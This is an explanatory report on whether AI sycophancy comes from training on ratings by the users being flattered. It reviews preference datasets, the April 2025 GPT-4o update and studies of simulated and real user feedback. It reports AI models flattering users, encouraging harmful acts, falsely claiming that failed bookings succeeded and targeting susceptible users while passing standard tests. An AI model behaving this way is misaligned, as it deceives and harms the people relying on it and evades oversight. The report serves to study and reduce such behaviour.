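A rater who prefers an assistant that accepts a true statement isn't rewarding sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They add that even rewarding agreement with correct users could cause problems, since a model trained on many such examples may learn to agree with users in general.

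The yes-or-no flags support their conclusion. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred reply contained inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 6.4%. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, was 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

Raters also avoided replies that wrongly challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, inappropriate pushback was 4.1 points less common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. This difference was about twice as large as the one for inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for validation may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

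The exception is the last row of the table. When Arena's visitors made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they preferred the more validating reply far more often than the less validating one. This fits the experiments in which people rated an assistant higher for defending their conduct in a quarrel. A company that trained on these votes would reward validation most strongly in one of the situations where users most need to hear the other side.

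This row probably rests on much less data than the overall gaps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 pairs. With only about 100 pairs, around half of them ties, the margin of error would be around 13 points either way. +23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but +3.4 and −2.3 could both be due to chance.

The gaps also depended on how open to feedback the user seemed in the message. The grader rated users as less open if they were defensive or treated the matter as settled. Among valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 for the least open users and 13.4 for the most open. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. For invalid claims by the most open users, the gap in Arena was −3.5, so these users may have slightly preferred criticism.

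These differences are between people who rated replies to their own messages, so they are better evidence about the psychological explanations than a comparison between datasets. The plausibility explanation predicts that users who are sure they are right will rate replies that agree with them as especially accurate. Self-enhancement could produce the same pattern if defensive users most need reassurance.

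These data don't measure compliments well, because the 0-to-6 score records whether the assistant endorsed a claim, and an assistant can call a user gifted while rejecting their claims. The rows about the user's actions or work come closest, since that category includes praise for plans and creative work. The gaps in those rows were similar to or smaller than those for valid factual claims, so these datasets provide no evidence that raters reward praise for their own work more than other kinds of agreement.

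### Why the datasets can't isolate the rater's role

The differences in the last row of the table could reflect how personally involved the raters were. The gap is largest for Arena, whose visitors are real users with their own questions. It is small for HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only acted as users, and slightly negative for Community Alignment, whose annotators were taking part in a study of values. If so, a company could make raters less susceptible to validation by making them less involved.

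The other rows don't fit, because the gaps for valid factual claims are almost identical in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and over all claims the more validating reply won equally often in both. Like Arena's visitors, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers rated replies addressed to them, so comparing the two groups can't show what happens when a company switches to raters who weren't part of the conversation. At most, it compares people who have a real question with people who may have invented one.

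Even that comparison is unreliable, because the datasets differ in so many other ways:

- **Prompts.** About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples included a factual claim and only 13% a moral or interpersonal one. In Community Alignment the figures were 59% and 30%. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who were unreceptive to disagreement.
- **Models.** HH-RLHF mostly contains replies from Anthropic's models of 2022. In Chatbot Arena, the two replies usually come from different models, so a visitor may prefer a validating reply because a more capable model wrote it.
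- **Instructions.** Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest replies. Arena gives its visitors no grading rubric.
- **Options.** Raters in Community Alignment chose among four replies instead of two. They could not vote for a tie, as Arena's visitors can.
- **Countries.** The HH-RLHF workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk lived in the United States, while Community Alignment drew on five countries.

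Researchers can adjust for some of these differences. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English examples in Community Alignment, the gap fell further, to 0.7, so language doesn't explain why it is low. Comparing claims of the same type, as the table does, removes some of the difference in prompts. But researchers can't adjust for the instructions, because all the evaluators for a given dataset had the same ones.

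Instructions could plausibly explain much of the contrast. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 when little was at stake to 16.3 when the user could come to serious harm. It fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, where workers had been told to reward honesty and might have taken that more seriously when a wrong answer was dangerous. The models' replies to dangerous questions might also have differed between the two datasets, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

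Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on who the raters are, what they see and what they are asked to judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used messages from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF to train a model on automated judges' scores, but they didn't train one on the human raters' choices.

### Having users and outsiders judge the same replies

Researchers could isolate the rater's role much better within one dataset by asking outsiders to judge pairs of replies that users had already judged, then computing the agreeability gap for each group. The prompts, models and number of options would be identical, so any difference between the two gaps would have to come from the raters. If the users' gap was 8.6 points and the outsiders' was 4.3, that difference would be 4.3 points.

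Researchers have had outsiders judge small samples from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, though not to study validation. To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, without knowing which model had written which reply. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83% of the time and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed the disagreements with voters mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Those could include cases where a voter rewarded an assistant for repeating the voter's own error, but the paper doesn't report whether voters preferred more validating replies than the students did.

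Researchers at Anthropic judged about 320 pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement could come from differences in how much the two groups reward validation, but it could also have many other causes.

Neither set of judgements would settle the question even if someone scored the replies for validation now. The Berkeley students had to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair, so their choices reflect extra effort as well as their position as outsiders. The samples are also too small. If outsiders disagree with users on a quarter of pairs and half of all pairs tie on validation, 320 comparisons would measure the difference between the two groups' gaps to within about 8 points, which is nearly as large as Arena's gap. To reliably detect that the outsiders' gap is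 half the users', researchers would need around 2,000 comparisons.

The outsiders would also need to see the same question and have roughly as much time as the users had. Users may still know things about their own situation that outsiders don't. The fairest test would use claims that anyone can check, such as whether a business can make up a $2 loss through higher sales, because a user's private knowledge is least likely to justify a different choice there.

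## What happened when models were trained on their users' own ratings

Preference datasets record what people chose, but not how training on those choices changes an assistant. OpenAI has described adding users' ratings to the training of one model, which it withdrew within days. Researchers have also trained models on ratings from simulated users, and Meta has trained one on real users' emoji reactions.

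### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

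OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

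The meal-kit example can show how an added signal could do this. Take the scores from the earlier comparison of strangers and users, and suppose the main signal puts the praise 0.20 below the criticism while users' thumbs put it 0.41 above. If users' ratings get a share w of the total weight, the praise leads by:

$$-0.20(1-w) + 0.41w = 0.61w - 0.20$$

The lead becomes positive once users' ratings have about a third of the weight. With the same training settings as in that comparison, the share of replies that praise the plan rises from 27% to 40% if users' ratings have a fifth of the weight, and to 63% if they have half the weight. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.

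Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions. The users seemed to like it. Staff experts also talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and that none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

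Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a clearer warning. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate people and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

OpenAI spent the two days after the release monitoring how people used the model. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

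The episode is good evidence that users' approval and expert judgement can diverge. It is weaker evidence of a target-observer gap, because the experts were talking to the model themselves and so were also targets of its flattery. Unlike ordinary users, they knew OpenAI's guidelines for the model, were looking for faults and had no personal stake in the answers. Many ordinary users also complained as soon as the update came out, so being the target didn't stop everyone from noticing the flattery.

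We also can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. However, they also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called several versions too sycophantic, including the March version that OpenAI restored. If the new thumbs signal arrived only in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. To measure the signal's effect, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without it.

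In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases, take expert testers more seriously, let some volunteers try new models early, and be willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. Most of these measures add outside judgement after training, and OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

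### An experiment with simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It held conversations with simulated users, and another language model generated the ratings those users would give. The researchers trained the assistant on the especially good and bad ratings, had it hold new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used four situations:

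| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the trained assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encouraged it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error, which the user couldn't see | Claimed the booking had succeeded, or discouraged the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user choosing the harmful option and enjoying it | Left out the dangers |
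| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking case, the user rated the false claim well because they couldn't see what had gone wrong, not out of vanity. An outsider reading the same conversation would have been fooled too, unless they could see the error message.

Not all users would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy situation again with two kinds of user. Some had background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest seemed independent and didn't reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. This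 happened even when the descriptions didn't reveal that the susceptible users were gullible, as long as something distinguished the groups.

Just 2% of users can have this effect because training that maximises ratings favours treating them differently. Suppose harmful encouragement gets 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else, while careful advice does the reverse. With 100 users, two of them susceptible, an assistant that is always careful scores 98 − 2 = 96 points, and one that always encourages harm scores −96. An assistant that encourages harm only with the two susceptible users and is careful with the rest scores 100.

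Behaviour like this is hard to catch with ordinary tests. The assistant trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests would probably catch an assistant that flatters everyone, but could miss one that flatters only the people most likely to reward it.

Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking situation, the assistant then stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking more often, which the automated judge was less likely to catch.

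Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the assistant usually has no information about who will rate its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't adapt to a particular rater's weaknesses. This limit is a reason to prefer third-party raters even if they enjoy flattery as much as users do. It doesn't apply when paid raters hold the conversations themselves, as the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF did.

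The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice situation is unrealistic, and they did not repeat the experiment with real people because of cost and ethical problems. They got similar results with other models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

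The GPT-4o episode has the opposite weakness. Its users were real, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Both cases suggest that training on user ratings can increase sycophancy, but the evidence from one doesn't confirm the details of the other. Many people noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within two days, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes the model singling out susceptible users.

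### A controlled test with real users

Meta ran an experiment that avoids both problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. All three versions were also rewarded for safety and helpfulness, and the helpfulness reward was based on trained annotators' choices. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

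| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | About 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | About 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | About 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Training on hearts gave the chatbot a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies that said goodbye were twice as likely as others to get one. As a result, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every message, even though the user was still talking.

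As hearts became more common, the helpfulness score fell. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, on which Meta trained its helpfulness model, the drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical reply from the baseline model to one from the aggressive model about 56% of the time. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that real users and outside raters would train a model differently, though the annotators' preference is only predicted. Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. They attribute the falling score to a limited training budget, since training a model more to earn hearts leaves less training for helpfulness.

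The experiment shows that training on real users' approval changes how a chatbot talks, but not that it makes the chatbot more sycophantic, because Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. A cheerful reply can still tell someone that their meal kits lose money. There is some reason for concern, though, because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it would do little to stop a warm but false reply from scoring well. Users also gave hearts to only one in every thousand replies, so the people who gave them were steering the chatbot for everyone else.

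### How companies have used ratings since

To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and made the scores part of the reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. A company can therefore reduce sycophancy substantially without relying on users to penalise it.

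Users' choices still influenced GPT-5 through ChatGPT's router, which selected either a fast model or a slower reasoning model to answer each message. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models and which replies they preferred. For emotionally sensitive conversations, OpenAI consulted more than 170 outside mental health experts.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5%. So even if a company keeps users' ratings out of the reward, their preferences may still shape the model through the company's business decisions.

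xAI published two results in November 2025 that closely resemble the GPT-4o episode. *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model beat the previous version in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic. But *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that it was also more sycophantic than Grok 4. On a test in which users suggest a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning on and 23% with it off, even though xAI had trained the model to be less sycophantic.

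These results don't show that users caused the increase, or that they liked Grok 4.1 because of it. xAI doesn't say who judged the comparisons, and its rewards came from AI models as well as human feedback. People may have preferred Grok 4.1 for its writing or its more natural conversation.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of ratings for Anthropic's Claude, gives a better idea of what companies would reward if they trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs was by sycophantically validating what the user already thought.

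Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to all three kinds of interaction, and also when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often because they expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted.

The study can't show that validation caused the higher ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. People who ask an assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory may also be unusually generous raters. Still, a company that trained a model on these ratings without correcting for this would tend to reward conversations in which users came away with false beliefs.

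## Having someone other than the user give the rating

Employers face a similar problem in job interviews. Applicants direct their charm at the interviewer, who usually also gives the score. Some employers have one person talk to the applicant while another listens and scores. An AI company does much the same when it pays strangers to compare replies to its users' messages.

### Evidence from job interviews

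Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled the results of 18 articles on how people try to make a good impression in interviews and at work. They separated self-focused tactics, such as talking up one's own achievements, from other-focused ones, such as flattering the interviewer or agreeing with their opinions. The latter are roughly what Jones called ingratiation. For interviews, they calculated the correlation between use of these tactics and applicants' ratings, corrected for measurement error. The brackets give the number of samples and the 95% confidence interval.

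| Tactics | Target gave the rating | Observer gave the rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 (23 samples; 0.19 to 0.35) | 0.11 (8 samples; −0.06 to 0.29) |
| Self-focused | 0.30 (15 samples; 0.21 to 0.40) | 0.13 (4 samples; −0.19 to 0.46) |
| Other-focused | 0.21 (8 samples; 0.09 to 0.33) | 0.09 (4 samples; 0.04 to 0.13) |

The correlations were less than half as strong when an observer gave the rating. If ingratiation and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 57% of applicants who ingratiate more than average get an above-average rating. With a correlation of 0.09, about 53% do.

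The evidence for a difference between targets and observers is weaker than these averages suggest, because so few samples used observers. The intervals for all tactics overlap, and a rough test from the published figures gives p = .10. The observers' interval for other-focused tactics is also misleadingly narrow, because the four samples happened to give similar results. Those samples contained only 396 people in total, which would normally leave a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, roughly twice the published one.

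The two columns also come largely from different studies, so the interviewers and observers mostly did not score the same applicants. Applicants used these tactics more in the studies where the target gave the rating, and the studies may have differed in other ways.

The gap also appears with tactics other than flattery. An applicant who boasts does nothing for the interviewer's self-esteem, yet the correlation for self-focused tactics fell by 0.17 when an observer rated, compared with 0.12 for other-focused tactics. Self-enhancement and reciprocity can't easily explain this, but mental load can. Peck and Levashina had predicted that interviewers might be too busy asking questions to separate an applicant's charm from their answers, or that taking part might keep interviewers more alert than someone who only listens. They concluded that the results supported the first prediction. Reading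 an assistant's reply is less demanding than interviewing, so an AI company might gain less from using observers than an employer would.

Peck and Levashina suggest that ratings may become more accurate if one person asks the questions and another gives the score, but only if impression management contaminates the rating. If the job involves winning over customers, an applicant who wins over the interviewer has shown a relevant skill, and the interviewer may be right to count it. Similarly, warmth is part of a good answer for a user who wants comfort after a bad day, but it shouldn't affect the rating of an assistant's answer about whether a meal-kit plan will make money.

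The same data give little support to two other obvious safeguards. Other-focused tactics had a slightly higher correlation with ratings in real interviews (0.20) than in mock ones (0.15). Peck and Levashina had expected interviewers with a real job to fill to be harder to sway, because they have to answer for their decisions, but this was true only for self-focused tactics. Knowing the person for a long time doesn't seem to help either. When supervisors rated their own employees' work, the correlation with other-focused tactics was 0.28, though only three samples measured it.

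### A model of the rater's choice

A simple model helps show what would and wouldn't change if a company replaced the user with another rater. It adds up the influences on the rater, measured in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the flattering reply A over the critical reply B are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Zero means an even split, and positive numbers mean the rater is more likely to choose A.

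$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = q + w + t$$

Here p is the probability that the rater picks A. The quality difference, q, is negative if A is the worse reply. The general appeal of warmth, w, is what A gains with any reader, and the target effect, t, is what A gains only with the person it praises.

Suppose that q is −0.5, w is 0.2 and t is 0.6, which are invented numbers. The last column of the table uses the idealised model of RLHF from earlier, with β at 5 and an untrained assistant that gives both replies equally often.

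| Rater | Log-odds of choosing A | Chooses A | Trained assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed user | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.3 | 57% | 82% |
| Third party | −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 | 43% | 18% |
| Role-playing rater who feels 70% of the target effect | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.42 = 0.12 | 53% | 65% |

Replacing the user with a third party shifts the choice by only 14 percentage points, but training amplifies this to a 64-point difference. Using a role-playing rater helps much less. With these numbers, a majority of role-players would choose B only if they felt less than half of the target effect.

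The company could easily lose the benefit if the third party rates carelessly. A rater who doesn't notice that every kit loses $2 may find the two replies equally good. Then q is zero, and the rater picks A 55% of the time, almost as often as the user does. Envy would have the opposite effect, adding a negative term for observers.

Flattery may change how people judge quality, which adding the terms ignores. A user who has just read that they have a real feel for the market may check the figures less carefully, in which case an outsider would help by more than the target effect alone. But users may also judge quality differently for good reasons, such as knowing about a deal with a supplier. If users and outsiders chose differently, we could measure the total difference but not how much came from vanity and how much from knowledge.

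### Raters who imagine being the user

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the target effect a role-playing rater feels. Cheng and colleagues found that people who only imagined a conflict preferred affirming replies about as much as people who discussed their own did. In the model, this means that either role-players feel nearly all of t or t is small.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently people judge a conversation when they take the perspective of someone in it. They recruited 124 people to read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and told them to take the perspective of the person looking for a film. Together, they scored 200 conversations on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport.

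The researchers then calculated reliability, which is 1 if scores differ only because the conversations differ, and 0 if they differ only because of the raters and chance. When the scores of about five raters were averaged, reliability was 0.69 for both accuracy and satisfaction, but 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. Outsiders therefore agreed more about whether the recommendations were good than about how well the two people got on, which is what flattery mainly concerns.

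Adding raters makes ratings more reliable, but it costs money, while a user's thumbs-up costs the company nothing. Researchers often call reliability above 0.75 good. By the standard formula, reaching 0.75 would take about 7 raters per conversation for satisfaction and 17 for rapport. Müller and colleagues paid each rater £3.75 for a batch of ten conversations, so this would cost roughly £2.60 per conversation for satisfaction and £6.40 for rapport.

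Reliable raters can still be wrong about the user, and Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people who had asked for films. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* has ratings from both users and outsiders. In one of its examples, a user told a chatbot how excited they were about moving out west, then rated how much they liked the conversation as 1 out of 5. Three outsiders, rating as though they were that user, gave it an average of 3.67.

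That is only one conversation, but the wider results also suggest that role-players had trouble recognising what users liked. Users preferred chatbots whose style seemed close to their own, with correlations of 0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in factual ones. Outsiders' judgements of how close the styles were only weakly related to users' preferences. The outsiders also disagreed with one another, with agreement below 0.25 on every question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A role-playing rater might therefore feel much of the pull of a compliment but still be a poor judge of what this particular user wants.

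### What outsiders still reward

A third party may still choose the warmer reply without trying to imagine being the user. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good or bad experiences that other people had supposedly had. For each account, they compared a reply from GPT-4 with one from a person and picked the one that addressed it better.

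In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained crisis-line volunteers. Participants who didn't know which reply was GPT-4's chose it about 74% of the time. In the fourth, participants rated GPT-4's replies as more validating than the volunteers' (3.54 vs. 3.24 out of 5) and more caring (3.24 vs. 2.69).

It was reasonable for raters to prefer a validating reply, because the accounts described feelings rather than flawed plans. The replies also differed in more than warmth, so the 74% doesn't measure w. But the raters still liked the comfort offered to someone else, even though they had nothing to gain from it.

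Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that people who receive such replies may judge them differently. Recipients may even be less generous than observers. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) contrasts two earlier findings. Clinicians who read patients' questions rated a chatbot's answers as more empathetic than doctors' answers, whereas people in conversations rated chatbots as less empathetic than human partners. These studies differed in many ways besides the rater's position, but the target effect could still be negative for sympathy even if it is positive for praise. Someone in distress may want sympathy from a person who can feel it, while a reader who is only judging the words has less reason to care about that.

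Outsiders respond differently to different kinds of pleasing behaviour. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The raters' judgements of sycophancy fell into three groups: obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), uncritical agreement (supporting the user's views without questioning them) and excitement (seeming enthusiastic about the conversation). The table shows how each correlated with other ratings in two studies with 586 participants in total.

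| How the chatbot seemed | Trust | Quality of information | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsequious | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.27 and −0.33 | 0.09 and −0.06 |
| Uncritically agreeing | −0.01 and 0.02 | −0.08 and 0.00 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
| Excited | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

Readers who thought the chatbot obsequious trusted it less. Those who noticed uncritical agreement trusted it almost as much as other readers did, and tended to find it more empathetic. Readers who thought it enthusiastic tended to rate it better on all three measures.

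These are correlations, so they can't show that flattery lowered anyone's trust. A reader who already distrusts a chatbot is more likely to call its praise "excessive". Rehani and colleagues also had no ratings from the users in the conversations, so those users might have shown the same pattern.

If outsiders do choose between replies this way, a company that relied on their ratings would train its assistant out of calling users' plans "inspired" but not out of agreeing with those plans. That could be worse than leaving the compliments in, if users find agreement more convincing without compliments, as Sun and Wang's results weakly suggest.

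Outside raters can also reward a reply for agreeing with the user's mistake, either because they share the mistake or because the reply is persuasive enough to fool them, as happened with some of the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study. A company can deal with both problems by choosing raters who know the subject and giving them time to look things up, but it would then be paying for expertise as well as independence from the user.

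### Automated judges

A language model acting as the outside rater has no obvious reason to be swayed by a compliment to the user. But it follows instructions about what to reward, and those instructions can favour agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training models on the scores of automated judges. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

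Each value also had an opposite rubric, which put the contrary quality first. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on each of the 40 rubrics. They gave every copy the same test messages and counted how often it agreed with a claim it should have challenged.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stressed the supportive value | 39.88% |
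| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stressed the opposite | 36.93% |

The supportive rubrics produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites for all 20 values, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. For supportiveness itself, the gap was 5.98 points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the experiment stopped.

From more than 3,600 candidate values, the researchers deliberately picked ones that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 at random, some of the gaps were reversed. They also used only one small model, so the result shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy but doesn't show how often companies' rubrics do.

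Inappropriate agreement was still about 37% with the rubrics that stressed the opposite values, so most of it had little to do with the choice of rubric. A company that rewrites its rubrics should therefore expect a modest improvement, and the same is probably true if it rewrites its guidelines for human raters. But rewriting a rubric is much cheaper than hiring different raters.

### What outsiders miss

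Outsiders have to infer what a user feels from what the user writes, and they are often wrong. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author in at least two of these.

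| Who labelled the posts | Share of authors' emotions found | Share of labels that matched the author's | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers similar to the author | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Strangers unlike the author | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

The percentages are averages across emotions, and a combined score of 1 would mean the labels matched the authors' perfectly. Even strangers similar to the author found fewer than a third of the emotions. Language models found more, though their labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar strangers.

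The task was hard, because it involved choosing among closely related emotions, and a rater who mistakes nervousness for fear may still pick the right reply. But some mistakes would matter. If a user writes "I suppose I'll just quit and sell meal kits", a stranger may read it as a firm decision when the user is really asking someone to talk them out of it.

Experts also have trouble matching users' ratings. For *Substance over Style* (2025), three experts read 155 conversations between users and an AI coach, then answered the same questions the users had. Their agreement with the users was low to moderate. An automated rater agreed with the users less than the experts did overall, but it came closer on whether the coaching had produced specific, measurable goals. Outsiders seem better at judging what a conversation achieved than how it felt to the user.

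A company that relies on outside raters may also train its assistant to give too little encouragement. Suppose the user raises the price of a meal kit to $10, so that each one earns $2, but is still nervous about the idea. An assistant that calls this a smart fix is accurate, and the user may need to hear it before going any further. An outside rater sees only the corrected sum and might prefer a reply that briefly confirms it. Raters who envy the user, or who have learned to treat all praise as flattery, would be more likely to make this mistake.

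Carebot, a chatbot specially trained to support young adult caregivers, may be an example. It did better than its competitors in automated tests. But when young adult caregivers used it to discuss their own concerns, they rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* gives several possible reasons besides the difference between observers and recipients. The automated tests covered single replies rather than whole conversations, and the main judge was the same model that had written Carebot's training data. Whatever the reason, a company using only the automated scores would have thought caregivers preferred Carebot.

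### Whose judgement should count

The case for outsiders has so far assumed that a good rating is an accurate one, but some questions about a reply have no accurate answer apart from what the user wants. If one user likes blunt criticism and another prefers to hear the good news first, an outsider has no standing to call either preference mistaken.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons a company might follow a rater's judgement. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, which means the company should follow their decision because of who they are, even if it disagrees.

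Companies that replace users with paid strangers usually also change the basis for the ratings. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's messages, and OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model "to our preferences". The researchers also marked down job candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Hiring on these terms may reduce the reward for flattery, but it also gives the company more control over what counts as a good reply. Coyne warns that this approach risks paternalism, though it makes clear that the company is responsible for the result.

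The Community Alignment dataset takes nearly the opposite approach. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), its annotators talked to the model about their own values, then ranked the replies by their "personal preferences, values, and interests". This makes each annotator the authority on their own preferences, but also the target of any flattery. The dataset's small agreeability gap is therefore not evidence in favour of using outside raters.

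A user's authority has limits, because a rating affects other people. Someone who enjoys being called inspired is entitled to an assistant that says so. But if the company adds that choice to its training data, the assistant also becomes more flattering towards users who would rather know about the $2 loss. Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a system everyone uses if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to be bound by them. The people who happen to press a thumbs-up button are not a random or representative group.

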